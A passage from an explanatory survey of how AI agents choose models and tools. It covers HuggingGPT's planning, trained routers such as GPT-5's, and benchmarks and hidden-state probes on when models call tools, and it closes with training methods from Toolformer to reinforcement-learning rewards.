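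LangChain's published example has 14 tools, including ones for image captioning, translation and text-to-speech, but no object detector. To count the objects in the airport photo, the planner would probably have to use the image question-answering tool, whereas the original HuggingGPT would have found a detector on Hugging Face. But the developer of the LangChain version knows which 14 tools might run and can test each of them.

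| Decision | HuggingGPT | LangChain agent | LangChain's version of HuggingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Whoever uploads models to Hugging Face, within 24 types of task | Developer | Developer |
| Shortlist | Code, by type of task and downloads | None, unless the developer adds one | None |
| Plan | Controller, all at once | Model, as results come in | Controller, all at once |
| Each pick | Controller, from the shortlist | Model picks the tool; developer picked the AI model behind it | Controller picks the tool; developer picked the AI model behind it |
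| Stopping point | Code, when the planned tasks are done | Model, up to a limit | Code, when the planned tasks are done |

### What happens when an early result is a surprise?

In another example from the HuggingGPT paper, a user asks what the animal in a picture is and what it is doing. The controller planned three tasks, and their results conflicted. The image classifier labelled the animal a tiger with 88.6% confidence, while the captioning model described "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock". The question-answering model gave "sitting" a score of 82.9% and "laying down" a score of 73.9%.

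HuggingGPT couldn't investigate this because the plan was complete, so the controller had to answer from the results it had. Its answer identified the animal as a tiger that was lying down and didn't mention a zebra. It gave 77.8% confidence that the animal was lying down, a number that doesn't appear in the results. The answer may well be right, since the caption also described the animal as lying down.

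An agent that works step by step could have run another classifier or asked the question-answering model directly, "Is this a tiger or a zebra?", though it might not have done either.

Another limitation is that the plan's format can specify that task 1 follows task 0 and uses its output, but not that task 1 should run only if task 0 finds something. Take the request "If there's a dog in this picture, tell me its breed." The controller has to decide whether to include the breed classifier before any model has checked for a dog. If it leaves the classifier out and there is a dog, the system can't name the breed. If it includes the classifier and the picture shows a cat, the classifier will probably name a dog breed anyway, and the controller has to recognize at the end that it should ignore that result.

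Planning first allows independent tasks to run in parallel, lets a person or a program check the whole plan before any task runs, and fixes the number of tasks from the start. Shen and colleagues compare their approach with that of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which plan the next task only after seeing the last result. They point out that such agents need many calls to the language model and that one mistake can send them into an endless loop. They also concede that a plan written in one go may contain wrong steps or be poor overall, and say it's hard to judge which approach is better.

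HuggingGPT can need more language-model calls than a LangChain agent. It writes the plan in one call, but it usually needs another call to select a model for each task and one more to write the answer. That makes five calls for three tasks, while a LangChain agent that calls three tools one after another needs four. HuggingGPT could still be faster, because it can make several of its selections at the same time and the agent's prompts get longer with each step. Endless loops were a real problem for agents in 2023, but developers can deal with them by limiting the number of steps.

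HuggingGPT's approach makes most sense when the results of one task are unlikely to change what should happen next. For example, a request to describe a photo and count the objects in it requires both tasks whatever the photo shows.

### Routers that learn which model is better

HuggingGPT's controller chose models from their descriptions, and the system did not learn whether those choices were good. Much of the later work on choosing between AI models has tried to fix this with trained routers, which use examples of how well each model did to learn where to send a request.

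*Breaking the Tie* (2026) defines routing in a way that makes the difference clear. For a request $x$ and models $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_N$, the router should choose

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \underset{\mathcal{M}_k}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathcal{U}(x, \mathcal{M}_k)$$

where the utility $\mathcal{U}$ is, for example, the quality of the model's answer. This looks like the formula for HuggingGPT's selection, but that one contained the probability that the controller would write a model's name. Here the quantity is how good the model's answer would be. The router can't know this in advance, so it has to predict it.

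Routers make this prediction in several ways. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) describes a router that finds the training requests most similar to the new one and averages how well each model did on them. Another router, HybridLLM, predicts how difficult a request is and sends it to either a small model or a large one. Some routers send the request to a cheap model before making any prediction, then turn to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful, a design that *RouteJudge* (2026) calls a cascade. This saves money on easy requests, but hard ones have to wait for two models.

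Whatever the method, a router has to consider the request and the model together. Suppose it gave each request a difficulty score $f(x)$, gave each model a quality score $g(\mathcal{M})$, and added them up. Model A would then beat model B whenever

$$f(x) + g(A) > f(x) + g(B)$$

and $f(x)$ cancels. The same model would win on every request, even if A is better at reading charts and B is better at recognizing animals. *LatentRouter* (2026) makes this point about models that read images, and its trained router compares what a picture and question require with what each model is good at. HuggingGPT's ranking by downloads has the same flaw within each type of task, because a model's downloads are the same whatever the user asks.

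The best-known trained router came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and what the user had asked for, so writing "think hard about this" could get a user the slower model. OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when users switched models by hand. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models.

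In ChatGPT, a trained router chose between two models that OpenAI had set. Users could influence the choice with their wording. Developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API chose among three model sizes themselves. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the largest cost 25 times as much per token as the smallest, and OpenAI didn't disclose how it built the router.

Many users disliked the result. Fortune (2025) reported complaints from people who had lost their favorite older models and from developers who saw worse performance, and many blamed the router. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Part of the trouble was surely that users lost a choice they were attached to, which would have happened even with a perfect router. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the computing and so has a reason to favor the fast model in borderline cases. Outsiders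 who don't know how the router works can't easily tell whether OpenAI does this.

Researchers don't usually test for this sort of dissatisfaction. *RouteJudge* points out that they normally judge a router by how well the models it selects score on a fixed benchmark. But users differ in how much they care about quality, price and speed, and may prefer a different model from the one that scores best.

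### Models that choose models step by step

The GPT-5 router chose a model for a whole response. A long task may need a strong model for one step but only a cheap one for the next, and some newer systems choose a model at each step. These systems work like a LangChain agent in which some of the tools are other language models.

In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained a small language model called Orchestrator to solve problems with the help of web search, a code interpreter, math and coding models, and large general models such as GPT-5. Orchestrator runs in an agent loop of up to 50 rounds and chooses which models to use from a set the developers provide.

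Before training anything, Su and colleagues asked existing models to choose among other models, as HuggingGPT had done. GPT-5 gave most of the work to the smaller, weaker GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mostly called GPT-5. The researchers see two biases in these results, one towards models from the same family and one towards the strongest model regardless of cost. The evidence for the first comes mainly from GPT-5. Qwen3-8B preferred GPT-5 even though it could have called Qwen3-32B, a larger model from its own family.

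On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-5 scored 35.1% with search and a code interpreter. When it could also call other models, including GPT-5 itself, its score fell to 21.2% because it kept picking a bad option. The average cost per problem also fell, from 30.2 cents to 17.8, but that saving doesn't justify the lower score.

Orchestrator started out as Qwen3-8B, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning: it attempts a problem many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt $\tau$ gets the reward

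$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M(\tau) \cdot P & \text{if it solves the problem} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M(\tau)$ is a list of measurements of the attempt: how often it called each tool, whether it succeeded, and how cheap and how fast it was. Each measurement is scaled so that the lowest value in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1. $P$ is a list of weights for how much the user cares about each measurement.

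For example, suppose the user cares equally about success and cost, and nothing else. One attempt solves the problem for 30 cents, a second solves it for 10, and a third spends 5 and fails. On the cost scale, the attempts get 0, 0.8 and 1. The first attempt's total reward is 1 (1 for success plus 0 for cost), and the second's is 1.8. The third gets no reward because it failed, even though it was the cheapest. The model therefore learns to save money only in ways that still solve the problem.

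With the same tools, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 30.6% to 37.1% and cut the average cost from 27.6 cents to 9.2 cents. But most of the score came from having strong models to call, because Qwen3-8B scored only 4.7% with just search and a code interpreter. Choosing which models and tools to include therefore mattered more here than training the model to choose among them.

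ToolOrchestra also addressed a weakness of HuggingGPT, its reliance on descriptions written by the models' makers. Su and colleagues instead gave each model ten training tasks and had another language model describe it based on its attempts and whether they succeeded. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the descriptions at least reflect actual performance. Orchestrator could use these descriptions for models that weren't used in its training. With a new set of models that didn't include GPT-5, every controller's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell, but Orchestrator still came first with 22.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 17.8%.

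Users could also influence which tools were chosen. The researchers added instructions to some problems, such as a preference for searching local files over the internet for privacy, and measured how well each controller followed them. On the Humanity's Last Exam problems, Orchestrator scored 46.7 and GPT-5 scored 34.6. Neither score is perfect, so a user with a strict privacy requirement would be better off if the developer removed the internet search tool.

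A system from September 2026 uses a separate trained router inside a team of agents. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), each step begins with a choice of role. The router then chooses a language model to play it, given the role and what the team has worked out so far. The probability that it picks model $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}_j}}$$

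where $\mathbf{a}$ is a list of numbers that represents the role and the state of the work, and $\mathbf{b}_i$ is a list computed from the description of model $i$. The better the two lists match, the likelier the pick. When earlier notes already contain most of the solution, the router can pick a cheaper model for the next step. The descriptions still matter, although here a small network processes them and no language model reads them in a prompt.

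Other systems leave the choice to the main language model. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing routers, includes a design called Router-R1. Its prompt lists the names and descriptions of several other models and instructs the main model to reason, before each call, about what information it needs and which model to call. The main model can call several others in turn, and it answers the question itself once it has enough information. This is an agent loop in which every tool is a language model. It closely resembles HuggingGPT's controller, but the main model can take each reply into account before choosing the next model.

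Developers who use a provider's API often still choose the model manually. In 2025, OpenAI planned to merge GPT-5's fast and slow models into one soon, which would have made the router unnecessary. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (October 2026) describes several models and advises developers on how to choose one for their workload. The developer then writes the model's name in the code, as the shop in the previous section did with `gpt-6.1-sol`, and every request goes to that model until somebody changes the line.

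## How does a model decide whether it needs a tool at all?

HuggingGPT's controller had to pick a model for every task in its plan. Most agents can also answer without calling anything, so they first have to decide whether to use a tool at all. A model overuses tools when it calls one for something it would have got right without it, which wastes money and time. It underuses them when it answers directly but needed a tool, which tends to produce wrong answers.

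### Too many calls, and sometimes too few

Most tests of tool use consist of tasks that require a tool, so they can't detect overuse. When2Tool, a benchmark from May 2026, mixes in many tasks that a model can do by itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built it from 18 environments, each with its own tools. The environments cover three kinds of need:

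| Why a model might need a tool | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too big | 20 + 20 | Multiply two 11-digit numbers |
| The model doesn't know the fact | The capital of France | The year of a treaty that the researchers invented |
| There are too many steps to track | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program that loops 20 times |

Each environment also has medium tasks, and three of the 18 chain three steps. To check the difficulty levels, the researchers first tested six open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, without tools. The models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

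When the models had tools but no instructions about when to use them, they made roughly one to two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them unaided. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on the same tasks. Its calls were probably less wasteful than they look, because it could solve only 37% of the tasks without help.

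Asking the model to use tools "only if necessary" changed very little. Telling it that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, so the model was skipping calls it needed.

However, that average combines very different results. The three smaller Qwen models lost between 16 and 19 points each, while Qwen3-32B lost less than one. The two Llama models made over a fifth fewer calls and became slightly more accurate, so one line in the prompt was enough for them.

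Sun and colleagues also prompted the models to reason first about whether they could solve the task without a tool. On easy tasks, this more than halved the accuracy Qwen3-14B lost per saved call, but its accuracy still suffered on hard tasks. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Some models underuse tools more than they overuse them. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. They first had each model try every problem ten times without the calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary if the model got any of the ten attempts wrong. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the problems and skipped necessary ones on only 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B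 made unnecessary calls on 15.0% and skipped necessary ones on 39.0%. On factual questions with a search tool, however, Qwen3-8B skipped more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones.

These percentages depend on how strictly one defines need. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time will get it right ten times in a row with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so Cheng and colleagues would count about 40% of such problems as needing a calculator. That standard seems reasonable for invoices but too strict for tasks where an occasional mistake does little harm.

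### Predicting need from hidden states

Models might call unnecessarily because nothing inside them distinguishes the tasks they can do from the ones they can't. Or the information might be there without affecting what they do. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. They did this separately for each model:

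1. They gave the model 900 tasks without tools and labelled each task 1 if the model failed and 0 if it succeeded.
2. They ran the model over each prompt and recorded the hidden states at the last token, before the model had written anything.
3. They fitted a classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states.

The classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the hidden states by a weight and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers from all the layers, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the predicted probability that the model needs a tool is

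$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ just squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

The researchers then tested the probes on 2,250 new tasks and reported the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The easiest way to understand it is as a probability. Pick one task at random that needs a tool and one that doesn't. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the first a higher score than the second:

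$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{needed}} > p_{\text{not needed}})$$

To compute a probe's AUROC, pair each task that needs a tool with each task that doesn't, and find the share of pairs in which the probe scores the first task higher, counting ties as half. Suppose three tasks that need a tool score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that don't score 0.5 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, points out that an advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't require choosing a cutoff first.

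The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for all six models, including the Llama models whose tool calls had collapsed when they were asked to reason.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to steer the models. If the predicted probability is below a cutoff, software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model continues the reply and can still do the opposite. The steering adds less than a millisecond per task. With a cutoff of 0.5, the models made 38% fewer tool calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

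The results again varied a lot by model. Qwen3-4B made 1,309 calls instead of 2,118 and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, even though it largely ignored the opening sentence. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and would have done better with the line about using tools sparingly, which had raised its accuracy by about two points.

The probe can also correct underuse of tools. On the tasks that chain three steps, Llama-3.3-70B called tools too rarely. Steering it with the probe raised its calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

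The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two facts, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's web searches from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that told the model tool use was *mandatory* cut searches further, to 367, and accuracy stayed at 26.0%. It isn't obvious why the prompt had this effect, but the result suggests that most of the saving didn't require a probe.

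### Do models "already know"?

Sun and colleagues' probe results don't quite establish the claim in their paper's title that agents already know when to call tools. A high AUROC means that a classifier can extract information about whether a tool is needed from the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general.

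The probe may have learned to recognize tasks that look hard. The hidden states represent the prompt, and anyone could tell that a prompt with two 11-digit numbers looks harder than "20 + 20" without knowing anything about the model's abilities. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a similar probe to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, while the full probe reached 0.881, so length explained only part of that probe's performance.

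Sun and colleagues partly tested this. Within the medium tasks alone, where the difficulty level can't help the probe, the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.91. For Qwen3-4B, they also trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of tool calls, steering with that probe gave 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original. But the original probe had more training examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be independent of surface cues. When they applied the When2Tool probe to real question-answering datasets without retraining it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

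Cheng and colleagues looked more directly at whether need influences the decision. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and one can compare the two directions by their cosine:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}, \mathbf{w}_{\text{call}}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{call}}}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}\| \, \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{call}}\|}$$

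A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If models called tools because of the need signal, one might expect a cosine well above 0. In the late layers at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its reply, it was close to 0. For Llama-3.1-70B it was -0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions, not much further from 0 than one would expect from two random directions in a space with that many dimensions.

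The researchers then pushed hidden states along the call direction. On arithmetic, this corrected at least 94.5% of the wrong decisions they tried it on, in both models they tested, so the call direction affects behavior. They didn't run this test for the need direction, and they describe their result for it as correlational.

They conclude that models have a "knowing-doing gap" because most errors occurred where the probe correctly detected whether a tool was needed but the model acted otherwise. This partly follows from the method, since they trained the probe to match the need labels and nobody trained the models to do so. The two directions also overlapped somewhat in the middle layers of the Qwen models, so need could still partly influence the decision earlier in the network.

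Software can often predict from a model's hidden states whether it needs a tool, and these predictions are often better than the model's own answers. On this evidence, that is a safer claim than saying that models "already know" whether they need one. When Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it needed a tool for each of 817 factual questions, it answered "no" every time. The prediction is useful whether or not the model uses it. When software forced or blocked calls according to the need probe, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong decisions on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Only people who run the model themselves can do this, since providers don't normally give developers access to hidden states.

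### Changing "write" to "discuss"

To find out what a model uses to decide whether to call a tool, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its behavior changes. In October 2026, Gong, Han and colleagues did this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, mainly with Qwen3-8B.

Researchers gave a model coding tasks and a single tool, `write_file`. If the request began "Write the function body in solve.py", the model called the tool. If it began "Discuss the function body in solve.py", the model replied in ordinary text. The verbs "add", "build", "complete" and "save" also led to calls, while "explore", "inspect", "review" and "study" didn't. The researchers collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb, keeping only pairs in which that difference changed whether the model called the tool.

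Qwen3-8B begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its reply reveals the decision. In the notation of the first section, the model settles between $\perp$ and $\mathcal{T}$ before it writes any tool's name. (Settings that force or forbid calls take this step away from it.)

Next, the researchers looked for where in the network the decision forms. They ran the model on a "discuss" prompt, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from the "write" prompt, and let the model continue. When they replaced the state at the last position of the prompt, at layer 24 of 36, the model called a tool every time.

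They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states at that point over 300 pairs:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \left( \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{write}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{discuss}} \right)$$

Here "write" and "discuss" stand for the two groups of verbs. The result, the tool-call vector, is a list of numbers that one can add to or subtract from any hidden state at that layer. Gong and colleagues tried it on the other 200 pairs and then on quite different prompts:

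| Prompts | Adding the vector produced a call | Subtracting it prevented a call |
|---|---|---|
| New coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no command, such as "Is it true that...?" | Not tested | 93.1% |
| Long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools | 70.0% | 36.7% |

For the second row, the researchers adjusted the vector's length to each kind of task. In the others they used it unchanged.

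The last row is the closest to what real agents do. The effects there are clearly weaker but still far from chance, since random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. Qwen3-8B also had the lowest rate of prevented calls among the seven models in the study, and the others ranged from 61.3% to 97.0%. Adding the vector had less consistent effects, producing calls 92.0% of the time in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B.

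The study also illustrates the earlier point about probes. A probe could tell "write" prompts from "discuss" prompts at layer 1, presumably because the verbs are different words, but the researchers could not reliably control the decision until a much later layer. When they tried layers 22 to 25, layer 24 was the first where the vector could both produce and prevent calls every time.

### A default to call

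Gong and colleagues found that tool use is better explained by the word "discuss" switching it off than by the word "write" switching it on.

The developer's part of the prompt consisted of the role instructions, the tool's listing, and a format template that shows how to write a tool call. The researchers removed these in different combinations and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would start a call. They used the "discuss" group of verbs and a set of neutral ones, such as "handle" and "process".

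| What the prompt contained | Neutral verb | "Discuss" group |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| No tool listing | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

When the prompt contained only the format template and listed no tools, the model still almost always began a tool call. The template creates a default to call, and the tool listing makes the decision depend more on what the user wants. The default applies only when there is something to do, as an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question didn't produce a call even with the full prompt.

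The researchers also broke the network's activity in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features, patterns that become active on certain kinds of text. Many features that were more active on "discuss" prompts moved the hidden state away from a tool call. Switching off five of them raised the share of "discuss" prompts that produced a call from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off five random features made almost no difference. In all seven models, verbs like "discuss" suppressed calls more than the other group of verbs encouraged them.

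The effect of each verb depends on which tools are available. "Review" led to a call 4% of the time when the only tool was `write_file`, and 100% of the time when it was `submit_review`. The hidden state reflects the available tools as well as the request. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) also found this in its work on vectors for particular tools.

Gong and colleagues didn't test whether models overuse tools because the template makes calling the default and the model holds back mainly when the user doesn't seem to be asking for an action. If that were the reason, "Compute exactly: 20 + 20" would get a calculator call however easy the sum is. Their prompts varied what the user asked for, while Sun and colleagues' tasks varied what the model could do alone. The explanation also fits the Llama models badly, since they often skipped the calculator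 when they needed it, and none of Gong and colleagues' seven models was a Llama.

### What about frontier models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers need access to the hidden states. Most of the models are also small. The seven in the causal study have between 4 and 24 billion parameters, and the main experiments used Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Many current models reason at length before they call a tool, so their first token doesn't determine whether they will call one, and the decision may form differently.

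It is still possible to study a closed model's behavior. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did this without web search, then with a search every time, and then with a free choice. Another language model scored the answers for factual accuracy. These are four of the results, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

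| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and scored no better than it did without searching. It made about the right number of searches, but many were on the wrong questions, so it made unnecessary searches and missed useful ones. Mistral never searched, even though searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13.

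The last column makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. For each question, it takes the higher-scoring of two answers, and some of the differences in score are due to luck, especially for GPT-5.5, which the researchers could run only with random sampling. Therefore, no real system could reach 0.94 by choosing better.

The table also shows that searching can do harm. Among the questions that GPT-OSS-120B answered well from memory, searching made 32% of the answers worse. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish need from utility, which is how much the tool improves the answer. A model that needs help may not benefit if the search returns nothing useful or the model misuses the result. Llama-3.2-3B used a calculator so badly that its score on a set of hard word problems fell from 0.14, when the researchers let it use the calculator on 20% of them, to 0.02, when it could use the calculator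 freely. Classifiers trained on hidden states predicted need fairly well but were unreliable at predicting utility, which makes sense because utility also depends on what the tool will return.

OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, and they may be better at judging when they need a tool. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, shows that recent models differ widely in how often they call tools. Claude Fable 5 made an average of 16.6 calls per question and GPT-5.6 Sol made 46.3, including about 21 web searches compared with Claude's four. Their scores were close, at 49.2% and 46.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made many calls it didn't need, or it may have split the same work into smaller searches. To find out, someone would have to take the tools away and see which questions it still got right.

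## How does a model learn to tell one tool from another?

After starting a tool call, a model has to write the tool's name. In the Tokyo example, it writes `get_weather` rather than `search_web` because training has made that name more likely after that question and those tool listings. Early researchers trained models to imitate good calls, while more recent ones mostly let models try calls and reward the attempts that work.

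### Keeping the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn tool use without people labelling good and bad calls. They took GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They made the training data out of ordinary web pages:

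1. GPT-J read a page and, following a few examples, inserted calls where they might help.
2. Software ran the calls.
3. Software kept a call only if its result made the following text easier for GPT-J to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on the pages with the surviving calls.

The third step relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a call comes just before token $x_i$ of a page with $n$ tokens. If the model also sees some extra text $z$, its loss on the rest of the page is

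$$L(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \, \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

The weights $w$ shrink quickly, so only the next five tokens count, and the first of them has a weight of 1/3. A call $c$ with result $r$ survives if

$$\min\big(L(\varnothing),\, L(c)\big) - L(c, r) \geq \tau$$

Here $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss with no call, $L(c)$ is the loss when the model sees the call but not its result, and $\tau$ is a margin that the researchers set for each tool. Because the formula uses the smaller of $L(\varnothing)$ and $L(c)$, a call can't qualify just because its wording helps the model predict the text.

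Suppose a page reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.03 after seeing the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)`, and 0.80 after also seeing the result, 0.29. If each of the next four tokens has the same probability in all three cases, the result lowers the loss by $\frac{1}{3}\ln(0.80/0.03) \approx 1.09$ compared with the call alone. The call would be kept if the required margin were 1.0, but not if it were 2.0.

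The filter was useful but noisy. Asking for the length of the Nile just before the text gave it lowered the loss by 2.08. Dividing 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" raised the loss slightly. But on a page promising a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned facts about a song called "Fast Train" and still lowered the loss by 0.92. Useful calls were also rare. With a margin of 1.0, only 994 examples with calculator calls survived.

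Even so, the trained model used the calculator on 97.9% of math problems. It scored 40.4% on one set of these problems, compared with 14.8% when the researchers disabled calls. They had also made calls more likely by starting one whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens.

Toolformer learned to use its five tools during training and doesn't read a list of available tools, so a developer who wanted to add a sixth would have to train it again. It also never learned to pass one tool's output to another, because the researchers generated the training calls for each tool separately.

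### Documentation and recorded solutions

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on the documentation of 1,645 APIs, each of which loads an AI model from one of three public collections. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each API without naming it, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer each request with the right call.

The Gorilla paper counts two kinds of mistake separately: picking the wrong API and inventing one that doesn't exist. On the Torch Hub collection, with no documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 got 38.7% of calls right, picked the wrong existing API in 24.7%, and invented an API in 36.6%. Gorilla, a model trained to write API calls, got 59.1% right, picked the wrong existing API in 33.9%, and invented one in 7.0%. Counting only calls to APIs that exist, GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and Gorilla 64%. On this collection, then, training taught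 the model much more about which APIs exist than about which one to choose.

Patil and colleagues also trained a version with documentation in the prompt, so that the model would learn to read it and could adapt when it changed. Reading documentation seems to be a separate skill. When they gave documentation to the version trained without it, even the correct page rarely helped, and pages from imperfect search software made the model perform much worse.

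*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a far larger catalogue of 16,464 APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI. ChatGPT wrote user requests that called for these APIs, then searched for solutions by making real calls, backing up and trying another route when one failed. The researchers kept 126,486 working solutions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, ToolLLaMA, to imitate them.

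ToolLLaMA could use APIs it had never met in training as long as it had their documentation. On requests that needed a single tool, it completed 57.0% when it had trained on the tools, 61.0% when the tools were new, and 62.0% when the tools' whole category was new. Across all the tests it averaged 66.7%, slightly above ChatGPT's 64.8%. (ChatGPT also did the grading, and it agreed with human graders 87.1% of the time.)

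Those scores depend heavily on letting the model go back and try different steps, which an agent that issues refunds couldn't do. When ToolLLaMA had to solve each request in a single run, its average fell to 29.0%, compared with 40.2% for ChatGPT.

Qin and colleagues had an answer key of APIs for each request. When they gave ToolLLaMA the five APIs that their search software ranked highest, instead of those in the key, its average score rose to 67.3%. The gain is tiny, but one would expect a loss if the key held the only right answers. They attribute the gain to substitutes that worked better than many of the APIs in the key. Such substitutes are a problem for any training method that treats one tool as correct and all others as wrong.

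### Rewarding the call or the finished task

Training a model only to imitate solutions doesn't show it what would have happened if it had picked another tool. According to *MATCH* (2026), imitation also generalizes poorly to new tools and unfamiliar arguments, though ToolLLaMA's results suggest it generalizes better than that. Reinforcement learning, which Su and colleagues used for Orchestrator, lets the model learn from its own attempts, and much of what it learns depends on how the researchers score them.

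One option is to score each call against a correct one. *ToolSample* (2025) divides the score into parts for the format, the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values. Suppose the correct call is `get_weather` with the location Tokyo. A call to `get_weather` with the location Kyoto earns everything except the credit for the value. A call to `search_web` earns credit only for its format, since the parameters count only when the tool is right. The model therefore gets useful feedback even from a partly wrong call. But the `search_web` call would get a lower score even though it might well have found the temperature.

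A more detailed reward isn't always better. *ToolRL* (2025) compared versions of a reward for tool use on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model recognized 56.44% of the cases in which none of its tools was relevant when trained with the original version, but only 24.84% when trained with a more detailed one.

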